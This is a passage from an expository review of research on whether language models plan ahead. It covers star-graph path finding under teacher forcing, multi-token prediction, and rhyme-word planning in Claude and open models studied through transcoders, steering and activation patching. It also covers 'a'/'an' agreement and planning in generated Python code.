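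- Connections: 4→8, 7→3, 9→5, 7→1, 3→9, 1→4
- Start: 7
- Goal: 8
- Correct path: 7, 1, 4, 8

The only real decision is the first one, between 3 and 1. The model can make it by working backwards. The connection to 8 comes from 4, the one to 4 comes from 1, and the one to 1 comes from the start, so the path begins with 1.

But under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct path so far whenever it predicts the next node:

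| Path so far | Next node | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | Trace the path back from the goal |
| 7, 1 | 4 | Look up the connection that starts at 1 |
| 7, 1, 4 | 8 | Look up the connection that starts at 4 |

The model quickly learns that, after the first step, it can ignore the goal and look up whichever node follows the last one. When it later writes a path by itself, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end. If it picks the arm that starts with 3, it writes 7, 3, 9, 5. Every step is a real connection, but the path ends at the wrong node.

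Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two kinds of transformer, including the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. Each model trained on up to 200,000 graphs until it fitted all of them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of arms, which is no better than choosing an arm at random. To check that the models were copying, the researchers gave them a random first node, and the models nearly always followed that node's arm to its end.

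This differs from the more common criticism of next-token prediction that small errors add up. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of tokens has only a 13% chance of writing 200 tokens without one, but software that detected mistakes and went back could correct them. In the star graph, the model's first prediction is no better than chance, so there is no good plan to recover.

### Why training misses the first step

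Surprisingly, the training does reward the right solution. Once the model has learned to copy, its loss is close to zero on the later nodes, but on the first node it is ln d for d arms, or about 0.69 with two. Tracing the path back from the goal would remove this loss, so looking ahead would improve the model's immediate prediction.

The solution is hard to find by small improvements. If the model gets one lookup wrong, it ends up at an arbitrary node in the graph, and its guess about the first node is no better than before. Suppose the model could do ten things at each of four steps. Only one of the 10,000 combinations helps, and trying the others gives no hint of which one. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn such a task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

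Each later node is one step of the backward trace, so these nodes could have provided the missing hints, but copying makes them useless for this. Copying also removes any reason for pre-caching, because the text already contains everything the later predictions would need from the starting position.

Two experiments support this explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, every node followed from the one before and even small models learned the task. In the second, they kept the original order but replaced the path so far with meaningless placeholders, so that there was nothing to copy. The models usually failed to learn this version. On some easier graphs, though, they learned to solve new examples, and their accuracy rose first on later nodes, as we would expect if they were working backwards.

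*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites earlier work showing that a transformer can also represent the solution in the original order, but calls it an open question whether a transformer can ever learn that solution through teacher forcing.

Chess is much easier to learn gradually. Razlighi and colleagues found that a crude rule solves 38% of their puzzles: give checkmate if possible, otherwise make the best capture, otherwise give check. A network can start with something like this and gain a little from each improvement, including lookahead that works in only some positions. This could explain why Leela learned to look ahead and the star-graph models didn't. But nobody has tested the explanation, and Leela's training differs in many other ways.

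### Predicting several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, the model has extra outputs that predict the second, third and later tokens ahead from the same position. With K outputs, the loss becomes

L = −Σₜ Σₖ log pₖ(wₜ₊ₖ | w₁, …, wₜ), for k from 1 to K

In the small graph, a model with three outputs has to predict 1, 4 and 8 after seeing only the starting node of the path. The 8 is easy because it is the goal. Finding the 4 takes one lookup back from the 8, and finding the 1 takes one more. Each step of the backward trace now has its own training signal.

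Training a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once works on some star graphs but not on a harder one. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that this method succeeds on star graphs where ordinary training fails, in experiments that include graphs with two arms. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token prediction with four outputs failed on a harder graph, with five arms and a path length of five, even though four outputs should reach at least to the node before the goal. The only method with perfect accuracy on that graph trained the model to predict the order in which upcoming tokens would appear.

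Another remedy changes the training data but not the training method. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes inserting a later node into the training text as a subgoal, before the path. With one version of this remedy, the model could solve graphs with two arms of length ten after writing its own subgoal.

Training a model to predict further ahead can also improve its next step in tasks where ordinary training already works fairly well. Razlighi and colleagues trained video models on chess puzzles, showing them either the first move alone or up to eight moves of the solution. With a million puzzles, the longer solutions raised accuracy on the first move from 33.7% to 41.7%. Accuracy improved even more for finding the first step of the best route across a map, but it didn't improve for Connect Four.

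The moves the chess model generated after its first move were a poor check on that move. The model generated the opponent's best reply 51% of the time after a correct first move but 29% of the time after a mistake, when the reply tended to make the mistake look good. The benefit seems to come more from what the model learns in training than from checking its moves as it plays.

For language, the extra outputs have a drawback, as with LightMTP. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compared several such methods on stories and found that those that predict additional tokens consistently made next-token prediction worse.

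### How far ahead the prompt's hidden states reach

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues compared tasks that need different amounts of lookahead. They trained models the size of GPT-3 Small, about 125 million parameters, on strings from an artificial grammar and on finding paths through graphs. Some models were trained with ordinary next-token prediction and others with multi-token prediction.

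Instead of relying on probes, they trained a separate network to compress the model's hidden states over the whole prompt into one of a limited number of codes. They did the same for the final hidden state behind each token the model went on to write. Then they counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

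The sum runs over all pairs of codes. If the prompt's code is independent of the later one, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b) and the result is zero. If there are two equally common codes and each always occurs with the same partner, the result is log 2. Compression discards information, so the numbers are useful only for comparing positions within one experiment.

On the grammar, the information fell quickly, to about a fifth of its first-token value ten tokens later. On the path-finding task it stayed high, and on short paths the prompt's hidden states held more information about the second node after the start than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, which would also fit the simple solution to the star graph.

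Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, with no nodes in common. When a model wrote one correct path, the researchers measured how much its earlier hidden states revealed about the other correct path, compared with the decoy:

| Task and training | Correct answers | Unused correct path / decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Short paths, next-token | 92% | 7.60 |
| Short paths, multi-token | 88% | 6.29 |
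| Long paths, next-token | 60% | 1.45 |
| Long paths, multi-token | 85% | 1.82 |

A ratio above 1 means that the model had more information about the correct path it didn't use than about the decoy. This resembles Leela's treatment of two good moves, but there was no patching to show whether the information affects the choice. The ratio might also have a simpler cause. A model that only marked the nodes next to the goal would favour the correct paths over the decoy without tracing either correct path in full.

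The accuracy figures may be more revealing. Short paths have four nodes and long ones six, including the start and the goal. If each graph has three ways out of the start, two correct and one a decoy, a model that picked one at random and copied the rest of the path would be correct at most two thirds of the time. On short paths, next-token training did far better than that, so it must have taught some lookahead. On long paths, next-token training didn't beat two thirds, but multi-token training did. This is roughly what the star-graph argument predicts, since each extra step makes the backward trace harder to discover.

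### When prediction is enough

Next-token training can therefore teach lookahead if the next token depends on later ones and partly working those out already improves the prediction. Short paths seem to meet both conditions, as does the choice between "a" and "an", which depends only on the following word. Training is likely to fail when the model must get a long chain of steps right before its predictions improve, and when seeing the earlier part of the answer makes the rest easy.

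It is less clear which of these ordinary text resembles. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that stories may be a case of failure. An author may decide on a character's secret first and build the opening conflict around it, but a model in training has already read both the conflict and the secret when it has to predict the resolution. They conjecture, but did not test, that the model will learn to resolve whatever it has read, and that its own stories will begin with arbitrary conflicts and end with forced resolutions.

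The star graph is an extreme case, though. Its arms look identical until the model has traced one all the way back. The opening of a story, by contrast, usually contains many small clues to what the author has planned, and a model that picks up even a few of them will predict the next words slightly better. People also often write out their intermediate steps, as in a mathematical proof, and each step makes the next one easier to learn.

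## Does a model choose a rhyme before it writes the line?

A model can complete a rhyming couplet without looking ahead. It can write most of the second line without representing any ending, then choose a final word that completes the sentence and rhymes with the last word of the first line.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call this improvisation, and they expected to find it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Inside the model, they found a representation of "rabbit" at the line break, before it wrote "His".

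### Candidate words at the line break

Their main tool was a transcoder, a separate network that imitates the feedforward part of a layer. It takes in the same vector h and learns to return nearly the same output by way of a long list of features z, almost all of them zero at any given token:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

output ≈ W₂z + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the vector that one feature contributes. Researchers suppress or inject a feature by changing its value in the list z, which gives a new list z′, and adding the difference W₂(z′ − z) to what the original model computes. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, in which a feature can also contribute to later layers.

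They then built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature raised the others in producing a particular output word. The transcoder reproduces the model imperfectly, so the graph is only a hypothesis about what the model does, and they tested it by suppressing and injecting features in the model itself.

The graph for "rabbit" began at the word "it", at the end of the first line, where features for the sounds "eet", "it" and "et" were active. These activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. The candidate-word features then activated features at the end of the second line that promote the output "rabbit".

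Lindsey and colleagues tested where these candidates matter by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting a "green" feature found in another poem, at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

The candidate rhymes also affected the words leading up to the end of the line. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features increased the activity of a group of features that are usually active just before comparisons such as "like a". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model used a different transition that suited "habit". Maar and colleagues give "His hunger was a powerful habit" as an example of a resulting line.

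The suppression result is the best evidence of planning in any of the couplet studies, for two reasons. First, "rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", yet suppressing one of them at the line break changed the middle of the line. That should not have happened if the model had kept only the rhyme sound until the end of the line. Second, suppression removes something the model had produced by itself, so a change in the line suggests that the model was using it. An injection can't show this.

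### How often Claude plans a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, though the line then usually didn't rhyme. After "There once was a bot named Claude", it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". After a line about boxes of books, it wrote of stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit".

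The injected word often came at the end of the line, which a change of topic alone doesn't explain. The model seems to treat a word at the injection position as the ending of the next line. A change of topic could still explain some results, because a model with a strong "rabbit" feature active will tend to write about rabbits whether or not it has planned how the line ends. One of the published success cases fits this explanation, since its line ends with "a timid hare", which neither rhymes with the first line nor matches the injected word.

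The 70% measures how well the model uses a word that researchers insert, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, which is the relevant figure for that. In the other half, they can't tell whether the model improvised or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

The paper also presents selected cases where its method worked. Across all the subjects it covers, its graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts tried. This selection doesn't weaken the "rabbit" result itself, but it leaves open how typical that result is. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model and the transcoder are both private, so several groups have looked for the same thing in open models.

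### The rhyme word and the line break

Maar and colleagues ran the broadest test, steering 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with 1 to 32 billion parameters (counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately). For each of ten rhyme sounds, they used 85 first lines to calculate the steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. They steered from one sound towards another and sampled 1,000 couplets for each pair of sounds.

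Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In nearly all of them, the steered second line ended in the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered line ended in the correct one. The main exceptions were two small base models that rhymed poorly even without steering. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism".

Steering at the line break, by contrast, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The activity of one feature in Gemma2 9B supports this result. The feature responds to words that rhyme with "night", and it is also active at the line break after a first line that ends in such a word, but not at the line break after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to the line breaks, and steering Llama at the line break doesn't work.

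Ma and Rui found the same division with different methods and larger models. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word a model would write. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, probes did much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. This gap was close to zero in the smaller Qwen and Llama models. In the Gemma models, it grew from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

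As with the animals in the story experiments, a rhyme that can be decoded from the model's activations is not necessarily planned. Ma and Rui point out that the line break may accumulate information about the preceding word through attention, without any later computation using it.

The next experiment used activation patching on five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word. The last words in each pair have nearly the same meaning but sound different, such as "fright" and "fear" or "bliss" and "joy". This is a good design because a patch from one line to the other introduces a new rhyme but very little new meaning. Each prompt also contained the first few words of the second line. When the state from "fear" replaced the one from "fright", a model continued "and hoped that" with "someone would appear".

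The table gives the percentage of second lines that used the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Figures of a few per cent are probably noise, since Qwen3 0.6B, which could hardly be redirected, also reached 7% at the line break. Gemma-3-27B is the only model that clearly uses the rhyme information there. The information can also be read from the other models, but this test doesn't clearly show that they use it.

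Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed how the information moves. In the early layers, only patching the last word had an effect. Around layer 30 that effect dropped sharply, and patching the line break then had the larger effect, which peaked at 63% at layer 33. The 95% confidence interval for that peak is wide (48% to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui also calculated steering vectors from far more examples, and these showed the same change at the same depth.

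### Five attention heads

Ma and Rui then asked how the rhyme gets from the last word to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. An attention layer has many heads, each of which reads from earlier positions differently. Patching any single head at the line break did nothing, so they ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the last word, and patched the top few together. Patching the top three had almost no effect, but patching the top five redirected 46% of the lines.

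This patch could also carry information from other parts of the line. To isolate what came from the last word, they ran the model on the original prompt, replaced only the hidden states at the last word, and recorded each head's output at the line break. They then ran the original prompt again without that replacement and inserted the recorded outputs for the five heads. This redirected 57% of the lines, about 90% as many as replacing the entire hidden state at layer 33. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads redirected none.

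Patching the feedforward layers at the line break in the same way also had no effect. This differs from Claude, where the transcoder features for "rabbit" and "habit" represent what feedforward layers compute. The result suggests that Gemma-3-27B mostly keeps a copy of the rhyme sound at the line break and hasn't yet worked out candidate words, at least not in a way that affects the output.

Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens in Gemma3 27B from attending to the line break, and the model still rhymed well. It also rhymed well when they blocked attention to only the last word before it. The model rhymed badly only when they blocked both. So the line break is sufficient for rhyming in Gemma3 27B but not necessary.

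### A replication and its correction

In April 2026, Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* appeared to independently confirm the Claude result in two very small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using publicly available cross-layer transcoders. Prolepsis is his term for a model committing to an outcome early and never correcting it. One of his prompts was a four-line poem that stops just before its last word. The third line ends in "about" and the fourth reads "And found a hidden passage". At each token in turn, he suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected one for "around".

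The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at almost every position but jumped to 0.457 at one. That position was the final token of the prompt, right before the rhyme word. An intervention there acts directly on the next word, so the result provides no evidence that the model had chosen the word in advance. The first version of the paper presented the result as a replication, and its graph has a single spike, much like the one for Claude. In July 2026 Jacopin added a note to the paper explaining this problem and reporting that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models.

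The paper therefore belongs with the negative results. Its other claim, that planning is invisible to methods that don't use a transcoder, is also too broad. Six such methods failed to redirect the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, but Maar and colleagues redirected rhymes in all their models with plain steering vectors, applied at the last word of the first line. So the July note restricts the claim to the six methods Jacopin tried.

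*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the follow-up experiments on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Randomly chosen features also had their largest effects at the final token, but these effects were far smaller. The position of the spike is therefore a general property of this kind of intervention.

He then ran a fairer test of planning. He ended the prompt at the line break, so the model had to write the whole fourth line, and injected the new word at that point. In Gemma 2 2B, "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected word but still ends in the poem's own rhyme. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose only from 21 to 38, and most of the increase came from lines that ended in "around" itself.

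In Claude, a word injected at the line break usually came last in the line, while in Gemma 2 2B it came first. The choice of features may explain part of this difference. Lindsey and colleagues started from features that the model had used to plan a word. Jacopin had no tool for finding such features in these models, so he searched for ones whose output vectors directly promote a word. Those features will tend to make the model write the word immediately.

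His last experiment avoids this problem because it uses no features. He took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line and swapped the entire hidden state at the line break, at every layer. Gemma 2 2B then used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap, a difference that could easily be chance. It kept its own rhyme about as often as before. The swapped states differed measurably, so the state at the line break contained some information about the rhyme word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

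Jacopin calls the result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", which seems right. The result agrees with the near-zero figures that Ma and Rui found at the line break in every Gemma-3 model below 27 billion parameters. It is weak evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which he thinks is hundreds of times larger. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma2 9B responds at the line break and Llama-3 70B doesn't. Something about the Gemma models' design or training must matter too.

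### Why a change at the rhyme word shows so little

According to Maar and colleagues, all models with at least one billion parameters plan for rhymes. But Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and conclude that even the largest rarely plans several tokens ahead. Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

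If someone edits the first line of a couplet to end in "pain" instead of "brick", any model that can rhyme will end the second line differently. The new rhyme is not evidence of planning, because even a model that improvises can look back at "pain" when it reaches the end of the second line.

Steering or patching the hidden state at the last word does nearly the same thing as changing the word itself. Maar and colleagues found that it works best in the lower layers, where the hidden state still mostly represents that word. Ma and Rui report successful patches right after the first layer. At that depth, replacing the state for "dark" with the state for "night" is hardly different from typing "night".

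Maar and colleagues' result shows that the second rhyme depends on the first, as it does in any model that rhymes, but it doesn't establish when the model chooses the second rhyme. They argue that if a position held no representation of the plan, an intervention there wouldn't predictably change the later rhyme. But the rhyme sound of "brick" is a fact about a word already in the text, and it affects the later rhyme whether the model uses it at the start of the second line or at the end.

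Hanna and Ameisen's own evidence for forward planning has the same weakness. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and injected those from another couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. They count this as forward planning, and it meets their causal condition as worded if a rhyme sound counts as a planned concept. But a model that looked back at the first line only when it had to produce the rhyming word would respond in the same way.

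### Looking back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen also have evidence about when models choose a rhyme, and it suggests that they do so by looking back at earlier text. They collected couplets that the Qwen-3 models completed correctly and traced which features led to the rhyme word. One example from the 14-billion-parameter model is "Fury burns where calm once stayed", followed by "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

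In the larger models, the process usually ran as follows:

1. The model starts the second line with little sign of preparation for the rhyme.
2. Partway through or later, features become active that mark the approaching end of a line of verse.
3. These features make attention heads look back to the end of the first line, which has features marking it as a line ending.
4. The heads bring the rhyme sound, such as "-ayed", into the second line.
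5. The rhyme sound stays active there until the model writes a word that fits.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this account by changing the features that mark an approaching line ending. When they strengthened these features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens sooner. Some produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time, even though they had all rhymed the same couplets correctly before. The lines remained fluent, so the intervention hadn't simply broken the models.

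If the model had fixed its rhyme at the start of the line, it isn't clear why it would need to look back for the rhyme later. The suppression experiment is therefore much better evidence about when a model fixes its rhyme than any intervention on the first line alone.

Even in Gemma2 9B, which responds strongly to steering at the line break, much of the effect comes late in the second line. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read the rhyme information. In four couplets they examined closely, changing only the output of these heads reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the model's next-token scores. The heads attend to the last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they significantly affect the next token only at certain points, usually towards the end.

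So the two conclusions are compatible once "planning" has a fixed meaning. In every model that can rhyme, the sound at the end of the first line affects the end of the second. Few of the open models seem to use that sound for anything else until they are well into the second line.

An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning. A line break has no sound of its own, so the model must have moved the rhyme information there. But the model may not have chosen a rhyme word yet. It could copy the sound "-ear" to the line break and attend to that copy six words later, just as other models attend to "fear" itself.

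### A rhyme sound or a particular word

To show that a model chose its rhyme word early, an experiment has to change the planned word without changing the rhyme sound. Suppressing "rabbit" in Claude did this, since the model switched to "habit", which has the same rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues tried something similar in open models and reported it in an appendix, although it seems to address the question more directly than their main results.

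One experiment gave Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", which rhymes with both "night" and "light". It then added a steering vector at the line break, made from first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other. If a model stored only the rhyme sound there, the vector would not affect which of the two words it wrote. In 500 samples per condition, steering changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B.

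The second figure is fairly large, which suggests that Gemma3 27B can use information about a particular word at the line break. However, the test used only one line, and the vector came from only a handful of prompts. Those prompts suggested "night" or "light" by their subject matter, so the vector probably carried some of that subject matter too. A line about darkness is more likely to end in "night" even if the model hasn't planned the word. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models, which would fit the result for Claude.

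### Do the words in between lead up to the rhyme?

Backward planning is the harder condition to meet. Ma and Rui don't test it, since they measure only the rhyme at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues compare the wording of lines before and after an intervention. Their examples are convincing, but the researchers don't measure how well the words leading up to the new ending suit it across many poems.

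Maar and colleagues devised a regeneration test to provide such a measure. They take a second line that the model has written, remove its last word and the whole first line, and ask the same model to complete it. For example, the model is given only "And stood for years, enduring every", without the first line that ended in "brick". If it still produces "trick" or another word that rhymes with "brick" unusually often, the remaining words in the second line must favour that rhyme.

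All 23 models beat the baseline, which is how often the other rhyme sounds turn up by chance. When a model was steered towards a new rhyme, the words it regenerated favoured the new sound about as strongly as the original words had favoured the original sound. This is evidence that the middle of the line depends on the intended rhyme or on something that goes with it.

The poem's subject could explain the rhyme without any planning. Many words that rhyme with "night" have to do with light and darkness. A first line ending in "bright" will often lead to a second line about the sky, and such a line tends to end in "night" or "light" even without an earlier line to rhyme with. Steering doesn't fully solve this problem, because the average hidden state for lines ending in "night", "light" and "bright" reflects what those words mean as well as how they sound. In one published example, steering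 changes "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in golden light", which could be preparation for a rhyme or just a line about light. Running the regeneration test on near-synonyms such as "fright" and "fear" would help to separate the two explanations.

In a more demanding test, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from each original line and from the line the model had written while they steered it towards a new rhyme. Then they steered the model towards that rhyme again and had it complete both lines. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme while writing the steered line, it should have found that rhyme more easily there than in the original line.

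The model reached the new rhyme about equally often whether it continued from the steered line or the original one. When it continued from the steered line without further steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the words written under steering had evidently not committed it to the new ending. The figure for the original lines was close to 100%, but the model had already rhymed those couplets correctly, so the comparison overstates the difference.

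The words in between did change. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than randomly sampled lines did. But backward planning also requires the new words to suit the new ending, and Hanna and Ameisen found at most a slight trend toward this in the larger models.

| Study | How it tests the words in between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Suppress or inject a word at the line break and compare the lines | The wording changes to suit the new ending |
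| Maar and colleagues | Remove the first line and ask for the missing last word | The intended rhyme sound is more common than chance |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Steer towards a new rhyme and see which line makes it easier to reach | Little or no difference |

The last two results can both be right. Without the first line, the model has no rhyme to match, so even a slight tendency in the remaining words will show up over thousands of samples. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line remains and steering strongly favours the new rhyme. The model can then end many different lines with that rhyme, which would hide a slight tendency. Most likely, the words in between slightly favour the rhyme in many open models, and only some of this tendency is preparation for it.

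When Qwen-3 prepares for a particular word, it seems to plan a phrase rather than a whole line. In a small minority of couplets from the 14-billion-parameter model, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific rhyme word that became active shortly before the model wrote it. These features often appeared when the rhyme word needed a few words before it. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

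## Do models plan outside poetry, and does the ability come from pretraining?

To write "in the night", a model has to prepare for "night" only two words ahead. Ordinary grammar often requires even less lookahead. The choice between "a" and "an" depends only on the next word, so grammatical agreement tests planning over a much shorter distance than a couplet does. It is also easier to score, because only one of the two articles is correct.

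### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A completed example about a biologist came first, so that the models would continue with an article and a noun. Of the 458 prompts, 105 called for "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen therefore measured recall for each article, which for "an" is the share of those 105 prompts where the model's top prediction was "an".

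Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never predicted "an". Recall for "an" then rose steadily with size but passed 0.8 only at 14 billion parameters. Recall counts only the top prediction, so raising the probability of "an" from 1% to 40% would not change a model's recall if "a" was still more likely. The ability may develop more gradually than the recall figures suggest.

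In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is", before the model has written anything. They activate features that promote the word itself, such as one for words starting with "acc", and those features activate others that promote "an". The "accountant" features represent accountants and don't seem to be specific to planning.

Hanna and Ameisen then set the noun features to zero on prompts that a model had got right, which made the correct article less likely. Multiplying the features by five on prompts that a model had got wrong made the correct article much more likely. Both effects appeared almost entirely on prompts that called for "an", which makes sense because a model can guess "a" without knowing the noun. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen features occasionally did harm, but multiplying random features didn't help.

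The vector for "accountant" might simply resemble the one for "an" and raise the score of "an" directly, without any computation about articles. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the changes while holding all the model's other features at their original values, which blocked indirect effects. Zeroing the noun features then did less harm, and multiplying them by five hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore seems to pass through the later features that promote articles, which makes this backward planning over the shortest distance the definition allows.

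Multiplying the features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so these models have part of the mechanism. Far fewer noun features were active when they wrongly chose "a" than when they correctly chose "an".

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have used up easier ways to reduce their loss. The low frequency of "an" makes this plausible. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, a 2023 forum post, counts about 12,000 uses of "an" in a sample of 10 million tokens. Reducing the loss on each "an" by 1 would reduce the average loss per token by only about 0.001.

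### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

One objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word that spans several tokens. Writing "an" would then be no more of a plan than writing the first syllable of a word. Hanna and Ameisen reply with a second task, in which a prompt such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should lead to "is 1". The model is much less likely to treat "is 1" as a single unit, yet features for the number 1 activate features that promote "is", and changing the number features again affects the choice of verb.

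The smaller models' mistakes seem to me a stronger reply than the larger models' successes.

Smaller models wrote "there are 1 dog", giving the right number even after the wrong verb. If "is 1" were one unit, a model that could work out the 1 should also have produced the "is". Working out the number and using it to choose the verb are evidently separate abilities. The second appeared only in larger models, and those with at least 8 billion parameters used "is" every time it was correct.

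Another result counts against the objection for articles too. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened noun features in the middle of children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. If the article and noun were a single unit, strengthening the noun should have produced the article too. However, strong steering could also explain the missing articles, because it can force a word out immediately.

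The mechanism doesn't carry over reliably to Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, as in "el pulpo" (the octopus). Recall for the feminine "la" never exceeded 0.6, and changing the noun features had little effect, mainly because few of them were active in the models. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is not very good at Spanish.

It did better in Chinese, where a measure word has to match the noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". In a test of only ten sentences, replacing one sentence's noun features with another's produced the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. The effect was about half as large when the other features were held fixed, so some nouns may promote their measure words directly.

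Planning over a few words of prose is much rarer. Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features that promote a particular word, such as "night" or "dream", while the models continued children's stories. Sometimes a model wrote a phrase that fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even at 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

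### Answers to questions

Maar and colleagues tested how 23 open models choose between "a" and "an" by steering their answers to questions. They used pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote 13 questions for each noun to calculate the steering vectors. They then added one noun's vector near the end of a question about the other, for example the "whale" vector in a question about elephants. In every model, steering towards a noun made that noun and its matching article more common in the answers. But when a question strongly suggested the other noun, the noun they steered towards appeared much less often than it did in answers to the questions written for it.

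These results don't show whether the model chose the noun first. The questions about elephants all lead to "an", so the steering vector may contain information about the article itself. A model steered towards "a" would then have to continue with a noun that fits it, such as "whale".

A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B addresses this problem. One prompt was the question "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", followed by the start of an answer, "Now there". When Maar and colleagues steered the model from 3 towards 1, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have affected the number by some route other than the verb. This control would be less useful in the two largest Qwen-3 models, which tended to write "1" after a wrong "is".

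However, this question wasn't typical:

| Correct answer | Steered towards | Verb changed | Number changed to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 52.8% | 0% |

With ten test questions for each answer, the question about keys could account for almost all of the 9.4%. The second row also fits the planning explanation poorly. If the model chooses the verb from a planned number, it is hard to see why the verb changed so often while the number never became 3. The vector may instead have carried information about singular and plural. Maar and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

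They also found that Gemma2 9B uses different attention heads for the two tasks. A head in layer 39 was particularly important for answering questions, while the two heads in layers 30 and 31 that carry rhyme information contributed little. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's view that planning abilities are piecemeal. In their view, a model learns to plan where doing so reduces its loss enough, and it ends up with separate mechanisms rather than one general planner.

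### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in short Python programs written by Gemma-2-2B, mostly in its instruction-tuned version. Testing every feature at every layer and token would have taken far too long, so they narrowed the search:

1. For one token of the program, they find a small set of features that can largely reproduce the model's prediction.
2. They keep the features that promote a token appearing later in the program, and group those that promote the same token from the same place.
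3. They subtract each group and check whether the model's new continuation meets their three conditions for planning.
4. If so, they search backwards for the earliest point at which this works.

They applied this procedure to 60 programming problems that the tuned model had solved. It gave 24 a clear label, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The model also switched between the two from one token to the next. They found only improvisation on the carrot couplet, which Claude had planned.

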